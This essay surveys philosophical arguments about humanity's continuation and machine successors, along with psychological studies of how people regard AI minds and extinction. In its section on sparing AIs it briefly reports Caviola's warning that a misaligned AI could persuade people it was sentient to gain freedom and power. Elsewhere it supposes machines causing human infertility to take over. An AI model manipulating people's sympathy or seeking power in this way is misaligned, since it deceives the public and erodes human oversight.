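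Scheffler then asks which activities we would still find worthwhile. Cancer research would seem less worthwhile because success may be a long way off and most of its value lies in the patients it would help over many years. The same goes for much other science, political activism and building anything intended to last. Scholars and artists might carry on, but he isn't sure, because they usually have an audience in mind. People would probably be less willing to have children who would die within thirty days of their own deaths. He thinks comfort and pleasure would be least affected.

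Our own deaths do not have this effect. People happily work on cures that they don't expect to live to see. Scheffler concludes that in some respects we care more that others live on after we die than that we ourselves survive.

The asteroid would also kill everyone we love, so it is hard to tell whether we are reacting to their deaths or to the end of humanity. Scheffler therefore uses a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no new people will be born. The novel's description of the result, quoted in a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, includes "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise". Scheffler thinks we would react in much the same way and that a wide range of activities would lose their value for us. According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*,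 these might even include the pleasures of food, drink and sex.

Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, two of the philosophers who commented on his lectures, doubted that so much would collapse. Frankfurt pointed to the things we value for their own sake, which might include playing music with friends. Avram Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, notes that some of the novel's characters have a more selfish reason for despair. They hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them when they are old.

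Hiller's main objection is to Scheffler's comparison between the lives of future people and our own. Suppose a traveller crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Her situation is worth 110 to her with both fruits and 100 if she loses the apples. If she then loses the oranges, she dies, and the value falls to 0. That doesn't mean oranges are worth ten times as much as apples, because if she had lost the oranges first, the apples would have kept her alive. We are like the traveller after she has lost the apples, since we all know that we will die. We would therefore find it catastrophic to lose future generations as well, but that doesn't show that we value them more than we would value living indefinitely ourselves.

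I think this refutes the comparison. Hiller goes further and argues that people who could live indefinitely might care very little about anyone who came later. Perhaps so, but the people who now have to decide whether to protect humanity are mortal. If their work matters to them partly because others will take it up, they have a reason to want people to come after them. Scheffler doesn't claim that everyone feels this way, and he admits that nobody can verify his guesses about how we would react.

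### Adding machines to the infertile world

Scheffler doesn't consider machines in these cases, so this is an extension of his thought experiment, and he may not share its conclusions. Suppose that people have become infertile for reasons unrelated to AI. A society of conscious machines already exists and will go on after the last human dies. The machines learned from human books and conversation, and they wish us well. How much of what people lost when they became infertile would these machines restore?

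Machine successors would do little to preserve people's reasons for doing medical research. They might well find a cure for cancer in two hundred years, but there would be no human patients left to take it. The cure might help dogs with cancer, but most people who go into oncology want to help other people. Machines could still speed up work on treatments for people who are alive now and nurse them in old age. If fear of a lonely and neglected old age is what makes people despair, as it partly is in James's novel, capable machines would remove much of that fear, even if they were no one's kin.

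Scholarship would do much better. A physicist could expect machines to test her theory and build on it, and a historian of the Reformation could expect them to read and correct her work for centuries. This assumes that the machines would take an interest in the work and not merely store it. Work on some subjects would also lose more than work on others. Machines might understand a novel about childbirth only as outsiders, although people enjoy Homer without ever having held a bronze spear.

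Family life is the hardest to restore. People who want to have a baby and see it grow up will not get this from a machine society, however friendly. It is a separate question whether they could come to regard a machine as their child, as is what makers owe to the minds they make. But Scheffler argues that children are only one of the things that connect us to the future. He thinks we also want to leave behind people who knew us and will remember us, so that the future seems more like "a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. He says these relationships need not be with biological descendants. A machine that had been someone's friend for forty years might remember her as well as a nephew would.

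He also thinks that people look to traditions and nations to preserve their values after they die. A machine society could keep up some traditions, such as chess or constitutional government. It might even observe a religion, though believers would probably disagree about whether that counted.

People would need different things from machine successors, depending on what they had hoped to leave behind. A physicist who wanted physics to continue would need the machines to be colleagues who care about physics, and someone who wanted to be remembered would need a friend among them. People who had mainly hoped to leave grandchildren would get the least from the machines. None of these people would have to think the machines were human, and only some would need to feel affection for them.

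The verdicts also depend on the machines being innocent. If they had made us infertile in order to take over, the historian might prefer having no readers to having machine readers.

### Unfinished business

The physicist might not mind who finishes her work as long as somebody does. Jonathan Knutzen (2023) develops a similar thought into a reason to regret extinction in *Unfinished Business*. He says that humanity has started some long projects and that it would be a shame to stop before they are done.

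Knutzen distinguishes between two kinds of value. Some things have *perpetuation-value*, meaning it is good for them to continue. Art is an example, because it has no goal that artists are getting closer to. Picasso is supposed to have said, after seeing the Lascaux cave paintings, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, so it also has *progress-value*, meaning it is good to complete it or at least get further. He thinks Scheffler's account deals mainly with preservation, and so gives no reason to prefer that culture progress rather than stand still forever.

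A project has progress-value only if its goal is worth reaching. Knutzen also thinks that the goal has to be a non-moral good, such as knowledge. Feeding everyone is more urgent than sending another probe into space, but it gives us a reason only to make sure that any people who exist don't go hungry, not to keep humanity going. Discovering whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might give us a reason to do that. The discovery could be valuable without making anyone better off, since we can imagine that scientific progress leaves future people exactly as happy as they would have been and still find it meaningful.

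To explain why people should care about discoveries they won't live to see, Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory although they never see the finish. The later runners he has in mind are future human beings. But he also says that we can find the achievement important whether or not we contribute to it, and on that view it is hard to see why the last runner couldn't be a machine. If the runners' shared victory is what matters, we return to the question of membership, because we have to ask whether the machine is on our team.

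It might also matter whether the machine can appreciate what it has found. Knutzen considers the objection that cultural progress could be like a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space but that nobody will ever see from there. He replies that science is different because individuals can take part in it and find it meaningful. An AI that felt nothing could write out a complete theory of physics after the last human had died, but nobody would understand it in the sense that scientists care about. Conscious machines curious about nature would avoid this problem.

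Unfinished business gives people a strong reason to prevent an extinction that leaves nobody behind, but only a weak reason to object if machines that are better scientists take over. It might even give people a reason to build those machines. Knutzen also accepts that if humanity completed its important projects and took on no new ones, his argument would give no reason to regret its extinction. He offers unfinished business as one reason among several.

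### The value of what already exists

In a 2017 paper that Finneron-Burns discusses at length, Johann Frick argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He says humanity is special because of capacities such as complex language, rational thought, responsiveness to moral reasons, making and appreciating art, and a sense of history. He adds that we have reason to want humanity to survive in a flourishing state, not merely to survive.

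Frick wants to explain why humanity should last without implying that there should be as many people as possible. If extinction were bad only because it prevented happy lives, it would be just as good for trillions of people to live all at once and then die out as for the same number to live over a much longer period. He argues that we can cherish and protect something without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns objects that he must be thinking of individual humans, since there can't be more than one humanity. But if respecting the value of humans doesn't commit us to making more of them, it allows them to die out. She agrees that we can want to preserve the Great Sphinx without wanting more sphinxes, but says that humanity is more like a forest, which we can keep only by planting new trees as the old ones die.

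I don't think her comparison hurts Frick much. Someone who wants to preserve a forest has a reason to replace the trees that die but no reason to cover the whole country with trees, and that is roughly the conclusion Frick wanted. The comparison leaves open how many trees make a forest, and so how many people humanity needs, but we don't need an exact number to see that one couple is too few.

Conscious machines might have all the capacities on Frick's list, and then they would presumably have final value too. But if they replaced us, something valuable would still be lost, just as planting a second forest doesn't preserve the first. To deny that loss, one would have to hold that only the capacities matter, not who has them. Frick's list could suggest this view, but he says that humanity is what we have reason to preserve.

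The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to conserve an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. Suppose a museum could burn a good painting and hang a slightly better one in its place. If only the amount of value on the wall mattered, the curator should burn the painting. Cohen would say that valuing a painting includes wanting *that* painting to survive. This reason to conserve things can be outweighed, and Cohen didn't think it protected an injustice just because the injustice already exists.

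Cohen was concerned with things such as institutions and works of art. If we extend his argument to humanity, it provides a direct reply to Shiller's plan to replace us with artificial minds. Even if their lives would be better, we have a reason not to exchange what exists for them, and we don't have to claim that human beings are superior. The argument also provides at least a partial reply to the man who dreads intermarriage, because his neighbours and their culture carry on in the children, whereas a world left to the machines has no human children. Once the machines existed and were valuable, the argument would give us a reason to protect them too.

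Machines could carry on some of what people want to conserve. They could look after paintings, speak English and keep a university running, perhaps for longer than we could. But they could not conserve the human race, just as a curator who burns a painting and hangs a finer one has not conserved the first. Our evolved descendants might conserve it, because a living thing can change a great deal and still be the same thing, as a forest does when new kinds of tree slowly spread through it.

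This gives a reason, which H lacked, to care about a boundary that includes evolved descendants and excludes machines built from scratch. But the boundary it supports differs slightly from H. In Sauchelli's example, people gradually replace their failing bodies with artificial parts. They would fall outside H, but someone who wanted to conserve the human race could reasonably count them as part of it because of their unbroken connection with us. She wouldn't need to see the machines as kin or allies.

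## How people come to see machines as part of their group or outside it

Many people have strong feelings about machines even if they have never considered whether humanity should be preserved. Some confide in a chatbot every evening, while others call robots "clankers", a slur that spread online in 2025. Psychologists have studied several steps that could lead to either attitude. People first notice features such as a machine's face or friendly tone and form a view about what kind of mind it has. They may then come to see it as part of their group or as an outsider, and may come to care what happens to it. These steps don't always happen in order, and some people care about a machine without believing that it has a mind.

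### What people notice and the minds they infer

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, asked 1,163 people online how wrong it would be to harm AIs that varied in 11 features. All 11 features made harming the AI seem worse. Those with the largest effects included a human-like body and four features that the researchers call prosocial: expressing emotions, recognising them in others, cooperating and making moral judgments.

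Ladak and his co-authors suggest that people may grant the highest moral consideration only to an AI with good intentions, because they often see AI as threatening. Their participants read descriptions and could take the good intentions as given, but people who deal with a real machine have to work out whether it is actually friendly.

When people judge minds, they tend to separate *agency*, which covers planning and acting, from *experience*, which covers sensing and feeling. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 AIs and other entities, placing the AIs between inanimate objects and ants for agency and giving them little experience. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they were willing to blame machines that they thought felt almost nothing, and held a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

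Making the machine more human-like hardly changes this, at least when people only imagine it. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes studies by Caviola and Ladak in which participants imagined an hour-long video call in the year 2200 with Emma, a warm and friendly new colleague whom nobody could tell from a human. They then learned that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Even so, 70% thought an ant was more *sentient* (more capable of feelings such as pleasure and pain) than Emma. Other groups imagined knowing Emma for a year, or learned that she was a digital replica of a human, with all the brain capacities that make people sentient. Some imagined her with a perfectly human-looking robot body, or with a biological body and a chip for a brain. None of these changes led participants to see her as much more sentient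 than the ant.

Caviola warns that people are bad at predicting how they will feel in situations they have never been in. Actually working with Emma for a year might change more minds than imagining it for a few seconds. But many participants gave as their reason that Emma isn't biological, and better acquaintance wouldn't change that. In a separate study by Carter Allen and Caviola, people attributed only about half as much sentience to a "digital human" as to a biological one, although both were described as having exactly the same capacities for experience. Many people seem to agree with Sauchelli's imagined supporters of H*, who think that minds like ours need living tissue.

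In one set of results, a human-like body was among the features that most made harming an AI seem wrong, but in the other it did very little to convince people that Emma could feel. The studies differ in other ways too, so this comparison proves nothing by itself, but it suggests that a body may increase concern without first convincing people that the AI has a mind.

People are more open-minded about machine minds in the abstract. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI already had subjective experience, a 30% chance that one would by 2034 and a 60% chance by 2100. The median researcher gave 1%, 25% and 70%. The median estimate of the chance that no AI ever would was 25% among the public and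 10% among researchers.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has tracked American attitudes since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey's initial results as the first nationally representative data on sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on a later wave, from November and December 2024. Of the 1,099 adults in its representative sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% believed that it didn't and 38% weren't sure. Asked whether sentient AI was possible at all, more people were undecided (40%) than said yes or said no. Nearly half the sample had no experience with any of the kinds of robots or AI the survey asked about, so many of these opinions may change once people have used such systems.

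### Autonomy and sentience

Stories about AI usually give a machine both feelings and a will of its own, so it is hard to know which of the two people are reacting to. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated them in four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and was happy for the rest of the day. Participants then read that the boss had blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime, and answered questions about Corion and about AI in general.

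The first experiment compared an autonomous Corion with one that had no autonomy, and the second compared a sentient Corion with one that felt nothing. The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of the answers. If *d* is 0.3, a random person from the group with the higher average will give a higher answer than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If *d* is 1.5, this rises to about 86%. The last column comes from the fourth and largest experiment, which varied both traits independently.

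| What people judged | Effect of autonomy (254 people) | Effect of sentience (256 people) | Both traits varied (1,451 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much mind Corion has | 1.47 | 2.14 | Each trait raised it |
| Whether people should treat AIs well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) | Each trait raised it a little |
| Whether fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 | Each trait raised it a little |
| Whether AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 | Only autonomy raised it, and barely |
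| Whether to ban advanced AI developments | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 | Neither trait had an effect |

In the second experiment, sentience made AI seem more harmful. People who read that Corion had feelings also concluded that it was much more autonomous, although nobody had told them so. In the third and fourth experiments, the researchers told participants separately whether it was autonomous, and sentience no longer affected perceived harm. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues therefore suggest that a machine with feelings may seem threatening because people assume it will also act autonomously. They also mention that changes in news about AI could explain the difference, since they ran the third experiment after the release of ChatGPT.

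The link between seeing a mind in an AI and moral concern for AIs is weak. In the fourth experiment, describing Corion as sentient explained about half of the variation in how much mind people saw in it, but only about 2% of the variation in how well they thought people should treat AIs. Part of the reason may be that the first question was about Corion and the second about robots and AIs in general. Someone might feel sorry for Corion without changing her view of other machines. People who read about a Corion with neither autonomy nor sentience showed the least moral consideration for AIs, but those who read about a Corion with both traits showed no more than those who read about one with only one of them.

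In all four experiments, people who saw AI as more harmful tended to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Autonomy made AI seem more harmful but did not increase support for bans. Its effect on perceived harm was so small that one would expect little change in support. An autonomous machine that reads about the weather without permission is also nearly harmless, and people may react quite differently when they learn that AI agents have broken into a company.

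All of these participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The 2024 AIMS survey compared 1,510 Prolific users with its representative sample and found significant differences on 82% of the questions. The Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. Demographic differences explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers can't correct for it simply by giving some participants more weight. A comparison between randomly assigned groups of Prolific users can still show how a description affects people like them, but it is a poor guide to how worried or sympathetic Americans are overall.

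### When likeness makes a machine an outsider

A machine's likeness to people can make it threatening, even though likeness might be expected to make it easier to accept. Psychologists distinguish *realistic* threats, such as those to jobs and safety, from *symbolic* threats, such as those to values and the sense that humans are unique. A robot that does our work is a realistic threat, and one that writes better love letters than we do may be a symbolic threat even if it takes no one's job.

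Pauketat, Shank and colleagues cite a study in which describing a robot as autonomous made people see it as a threat to their safety and resources, and to their identity and uniqueness as humans. The description also increased support for halting robotics research. Other work they cite suggests that when AIs have human attributes, people look for new ways to tell humans apart from them. People seem to feel threatened by machines with capacities they think of as uniquely human, such as autonomy. They find it less threatening for a nonhuman to feel pain, because chimpanzees and chickens already do.

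Machines may not win acceptance as kin just by becoming more like us. People may sympathize with a machine because it seems able to suffer, yet be hostile to the same machine because it makes its own choices. A successor to humanity could hardly hold the leading place on Earth without making its own choices.

Dreksler and colleagues asked the public and AI researchers what should follow if people were confident that an AI had subjective experience. Strong majorities of both groups agreed that such an AI should have responsibilities, such as behaving honestly and being accountable for its actions. More people agreed than disagreed that it deserved some protections, including being "cared for like pets". Citizenship, voting and other civil and political rights had some of the least support. Support for protecting these AIs was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer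 to support for protecting businesses.

The survey's closest measures of group membership are its questions about citizenship and votes. Respondents were mostly unwilling to grant either to a machine, even one they were sure could feel, though they would give it some moral weight and hold it to human standards. Among the public, 59% agreed that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed.

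Many people would prefer that nobody made such machines. In the representative AIMS sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI in 2024, up from 58% in 2021. But in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, only 31% of the public supported a government ban on AIs with subjective experience, while 41% opposed it. The AIMS figure excludes people with no opinion, but excluding them from the other survey raises support only to about 43%. Small differences in wording may therefore matter a good deal. Support for a ban is also hard to interpret, because some people may want to keep machines out of human society and others to spare them servitude.

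### How outsiders can unite people

People need very little encouragement to form groups. In some experiments, psychologists divide strangers by their taste in paintings or by the toss of a coin. The participants never meet and gain nothing by favouring their own side, but they still tend to award it more points. Putting a robot on someone's team might likewise lead that person to see it as part of their group. But this sense of belonging is weak, and people who would award a group member a few extra points would not give that member political power over them.

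For now, people tend to see AIs as an outgroup, according to research that Pauketat, Shank and colleagues cite. That might improve relations among humans. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, propose that when people are more aware of robot workers, differences of race and religion between humans seem less important. They call the resulting sense of a common human identity *panhumanism*, and report that six studies with 3,312 participants in total support their hypothesis. In a commentary, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, they compare the effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which humanity unites against invading aliens.

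If this research is right, people may come to identify with humanity because machines are not part of it. That would count against the psychological reading of the claim about kin and allies, which says people will act to protect humanity only if they identify with its machine successors. But it wouldn't refute it, because someone can become less prejudiced against foreigners without doing anything about extinction. The robots studied were also rivals for jobs, and people might feel differently about machines that could replace the whole species.

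Automation can also divide people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* links automation to tension between native-born workers and immigrants, whom people often see as threats to their jobs. Jackson and his co-authors themselves found high levels of prejudice in the countries that are automating fastest. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, their explanation is that the effect depends on how people picture automation. If jobs slowly disappear because employers don't replace workers who leave, people face more competition with no obvious culprit, and they turn on each other. If people picture a robot taking a person's place, they may feel solidarity with everyone else it could replace.

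If this explanation is right, panhuman feeling would be least likely to arise if humanity lost control to AI passively, because people would see no invader, as they would in an attack by machines. However, nobody knows whether a result about jobs would carry over to loss of control.

Seeing machines as more human may worsen how people see each other. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) reports experiments in which people interacted with robots or virtual assistants that displayed strong emotional intelligence. Participants tended to see these machines as more human-like, and could also come to see other people as less human. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on panhumanism, since a robot we see as a rival may remind us of what we share with other humans, while one that seems to understand us may make those humans seem less special.

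### Sparing an AI that few people think can suffer

People's stated concern for machines can be tested by whether they will give something up for them. Allen and Caviola had participants play three rounds of a game with a version of ChatGPT. In each round, participants could earn a small bonus by "harming" the AI, which then produced a long description of its suffering, or forgo the money and receive a message of gratitude. In the first version, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, 394 participants chose harm in an average of 1.8 of the three rounds. In a later version, *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 US participants did so in 1.4 rounds, and they became less willing to cause harm in later interactions.

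Most participants did not believe the AI could feel anything. In the first version, they rated its capacity to suffer at an average of 9.5 on a scale where 100 was the human level. After the game, when many of them had read its pleas, the average rose only to 15.1. Many of those reluctant to harm the AI said that doing so was "just wrong", or that it would reflect bad character or a wider tendency to harm others.

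These results are striking, but people still chose harm about 60% of the time in the first version and almost half the time in the second. The sum at stake was small, and some people would presumably pay a little to avoid reading a page of pleading, whoever or whatever wrote it. The participants' stated reasons were also partly about themselves. A person can refuse to tear the head off a child's doll without believing that the doll would mind, let alone thinking of it as one of us.

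So people can show some concern for an AI without believing it has a mind or identifying with it. In the later version, participants who were more selfish or scored higher on psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI, while women and older people were less willing. We would expect roughly this pattern if people apply their ordinary moral habits to anything that responds like a person.

These habits are easy to exploit. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cites a study by Allen and Caviola in which a short conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for the moral importance of digital humans significantly increased participants' concern for them. Caviola warns that a misaligned AI could persuade people that it was sentient to gain more freedom and power. If people let sympathy decide which machines they trust, they will put the most trust in those best at arousing it, which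 may not be the safest.

### Attachment to companions

People can form bonds with chatbots over months that an hour-long study can't produce. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who used either ChatGPT or Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or romantic partner. All had used it for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers also interviewed 30 users in depth. Many had formed deep attachments but denied that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience or that it should have rights, a combination the researchers call *bounded personhood*.

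The attachments are strong enough to cause grief. When Replika removed erotic features from its companions, many users were distressed and compared what they had lost to a real romantic partnership. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored it. These users acted to keep a machine in existence, but they were also trying to get back something they enjoyed, so their complaints don't show how much they cared about the model for its own sake.

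Manoli and colleagues found that users valued the chatbot for some things a human friend could also provide, such as emotional resonance, but also for being always available and endlessly tolerant. Human relatives aren't like that, and a machine successor might not be either. An artificial society in charge of the Earth would have its own concerns, and someone who loves a companion because it asks nothing of them may feel very differently about a machine that can tell them what to do.

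It isn't clear whether affection for one machine spreads to others. Replika users were generally more positive about AI than ChatGPT users. Having an artificial friend may have caused this, but people who already liked AI may have been more likely to want one. Caviola expects people to favour the AIs they talk to and overlook those that work in the background, much as they dote on pets and ignore animals in factory farms. If he is right, many people could love their AI companions and still be indifferent to machines in general.

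### Kinship as a relationship

Someone might object that all this puts too much weight on machines' inner qualities and too little on how we live with them. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, argue that nobody can verify whether an AI is conscious, and that moral standing should depend instead on the relationships between people and AI systems. They propose several levels of standing rather than a yes or no. They don't claim that current systems are conscious, and their main examples, including the distress of Replika users, are of harm to people.

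Some Indigenous traditions have long counted animals, rivers or stones among a people's relatives, and the southern African idea of *ubuntu* holds that a person becomes a person through other people. In these traditions, kinship depends on what the parties owe each other. People who call a river a relative accept duties towards it, without having to suppose that it thinks as they do or descends from them. So a machine could in principle be kin without passing any test of consciousness. But these traditions don't automatically extend to machines. A river has sustained the people who live beside it for centuries, whereas a company may withdraw a chatbot a year or two after releasing it. And a follower of *ubuntu* might well conclude that an AI cannot become a person, because that takes a community of people.

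A relational view also has trouble with machines that nobody has met. People can owe something to an AI they have worked with for years, but nobody alive today has such a history with a future machine society. It also seems wrong for standing to depend entirely on affection, since a suffering machine in a data centre would then count for less than a cheerful one with a pleasant voice. Pasandi and Pasandi base standing on capability as well as relationships, which partly answers this worry but brings back some of the questions about inner qualities that they wanted to avoid.

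Writers often say that attitudes to machines differ between cultures, usually citing Japan. Caviola writes that people there are more inclined to attribute sentience or even souls to non-biological things, but he gives no figures. He also mentions a 2008 study in which samples from Australia, China and Italy all placed robots near the bottom of the scale for emotion. The study didn't include Japan, so it can't settle the claim, but it suggests that people in very different countries can agree about machines.

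Techno-animism, the belief that spirits or souls can inhabit technology, varies within countries as well as between them. In *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, it was one of the strongest predictors of whether individuals gave AIs moral consideration, along with a bias based on what a mind is made of, positive emotions and identifying as a fan of science fiction. Two people on the same street may therefore differ more in their views of machines than two countries do on average. A proper test of the claim about Japan would ask comparable samples in different countries the same questions. It would also measure how people treat a machine when they have something to lose, because someone who believes it has a spirit may still not share money with it.

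### A chatbot now and a machine society later

Most of this research is about machines that exist today or a single imaginary one, but people may see future machines differently. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* found that people attributed more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones, and more value as feeling entities. So someone who doesn't care about a chatbot's feelings might still care about its successors. But Emma, who lived in the year 2200, ranked below an ant. Caviola notes that people seem more willing to believe in machine feelings when they think about the future in general than when they meet a particular example.

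A machine successor would also differ from Corion and Emma because it would have taken over humanity's leading place. One of the statements that Pauketat, Shank and colleagues used is that it is wrong to damage robots without their consent. A person may agree with this and still be appalled at the thought of robots running the world. Responses to such statements are some evidence of whether people grant robots moral status, but they don't establish whether people see robots as members of their group.

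Researchers could find out whether people identify with a machine society by asking whether they would be proud of discoveries it made after the last human had died, or would feel its destruction as their own loss. The answers would probably depend on how the machines had come to power, as with the historian and her machine readers.

Surveys mostly show fear of machines as a group. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues report that 48% of US adults in the 2023 wave of the AIMS survey agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. Some of them may well have been fond of a chatbot. A good friend in a foreign country often improves people's opinion of that country but rarely makes them want to be ruled by it, and fondness for a chatbot may affect their view of machines in the same way.

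## What moves people to act against extinction

People can care about human extinction without having any opinion about the machines that might follow. But if the psychological reading is right, they won't act to prevent extinction unless they identify with those machines. One way to test this is to ask people about extinction without mentioning machine successors, as the main studies of the subject have done.

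### Lost lives and lost futures

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, but predicted that most people would disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction with slightly different outcomes:

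- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 100%

They dropped the word "peace" because of its pleasant associations, and chose 80% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover.

Participants first ranked the outcomes. Most ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst, and these participants then said which difference in badness was greater. Someone who counts only deaths will choose the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying, because it involves four times as many deaths as the difference between 80% and 100%. People who choose the second difference think extinction is *uniquely bad*, because they see something terrible in it besides the extra deaths.

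Other participants saw altered versions, including one in which the victims were zebras and another in which the catastrophe sterilized people without killing anyone. In a third, the outcomes were the original ones, but participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but would have no future if everyone died. In the last version, participants read that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression. This future would follow even the 80% catastrophe, once the population had recovered.

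The table gives the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the usual order. The last column covers people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
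| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the US sample 855 and the student sample 196. Another 183 Americans took part in a preliminary study, in which 78% said that human extinction would be bad. (The paper gives a total of 2,507 for the public and the students, although the samples it lists add up to 2,485.)

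Parfit was right that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the victims, which they do less when the victims are zebras or when humanity is sterilized but nobody dies. The sterilization scenario resembles the infertile world that Scheffler used to separate the end of humanity from the deaths of people we love. In Britain, it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, but the increase in the United States was not statistically significant. Schubert says in a blog post that people's judgments on this subject may be relatively unstable, partly because most of them haven't thought about it much.

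### What a good future adds

The promise of a very good future had the largest effect. Like the reminder, it drew attention to the long term, but it also described what the long term would be like. Because it raised the share well above where the reminder did, Schubert and colleagues conclude that people care how good the future would be as well as whether there is one. If so, many people want to prevent extinction both to save those now alive and to keep humanity from missing the future it could have had.

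The two versions also differed in that only the one about the good future said that, if everybody died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Some of its readers may have been responding to that sentence more than to the happiness. This matters mainly for the question of machine successors, which might keep the knowledge and some of the culture but could not supply the happy human beings. An experiment that left the sentence out would show how much of the effect was due to it.

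No version mentioned machines, and the happy future belonged to "humanity", so a feeling of kinship with AI did not change the participants' minds. A happy machine civilisation might have impressed them just as much. Researchers could test this by adding such a civilisation to the outcome in which everyone dies. If people mainly want the future to contain happiness, fewer of them should then find extinction uniquely bad.

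These findings show only how bad people judge extinction to be. The closest the research comes to action is its evidence on people devoted to reducing existential risk. Of the 28 who saw the original version and ranked the outcomes in the usual order, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be a key motivator for such people. They may also have adopted it after taking up the cause, since the researchers recruited them through the effective altruism movement's newsletter and online groups about existential risk, where Parfit's argument is well known. People can also be moved to act without sharing Parfit's view, because the deaths of eight billion people would be reason enough on their own.

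### Concern without priority

People who think extinction would be terrible may still want their government to deal with hospitals first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 participants, 143 of them in China and the rest in the United States. In the three studies that were surveys, between 66% and 70% of people said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years, and fewer than 10% said it would be good.

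The median American participant estimated the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant said 15%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The median American said the chance would have to reach 30% for preventing extinction to become the highest priority of governments and society, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. These thresholds are demanding, since even a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average.

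People's answers weren't very consistent. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. But 71% of the same people said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate to deserve that priority, so at least a third must have given both answers. When a different group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

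Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of getting people to give extinction a higher priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, to make them notice how much worse losing the whole world would be. This group's median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, against 20% for the others, yet they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as education and homelessness than the others did. In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. The lesson changed neither their threshold nor their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

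The researchers think these priorities may be relatively fixed, but a comparison of their two experiments gives some reason to doubt this. Both used a scale from −3 (strongly preferring the other issues) to +3 (strongly preferring to reduce the risk of extinction). People who received no lesson or extra question averaged +0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other, a gap far larger than the effect of either attempt at persuasion. Participants weren't randomly divided between the experiments, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but the two groups had answered different questions beforehand, which may have changed how they saw the choice.

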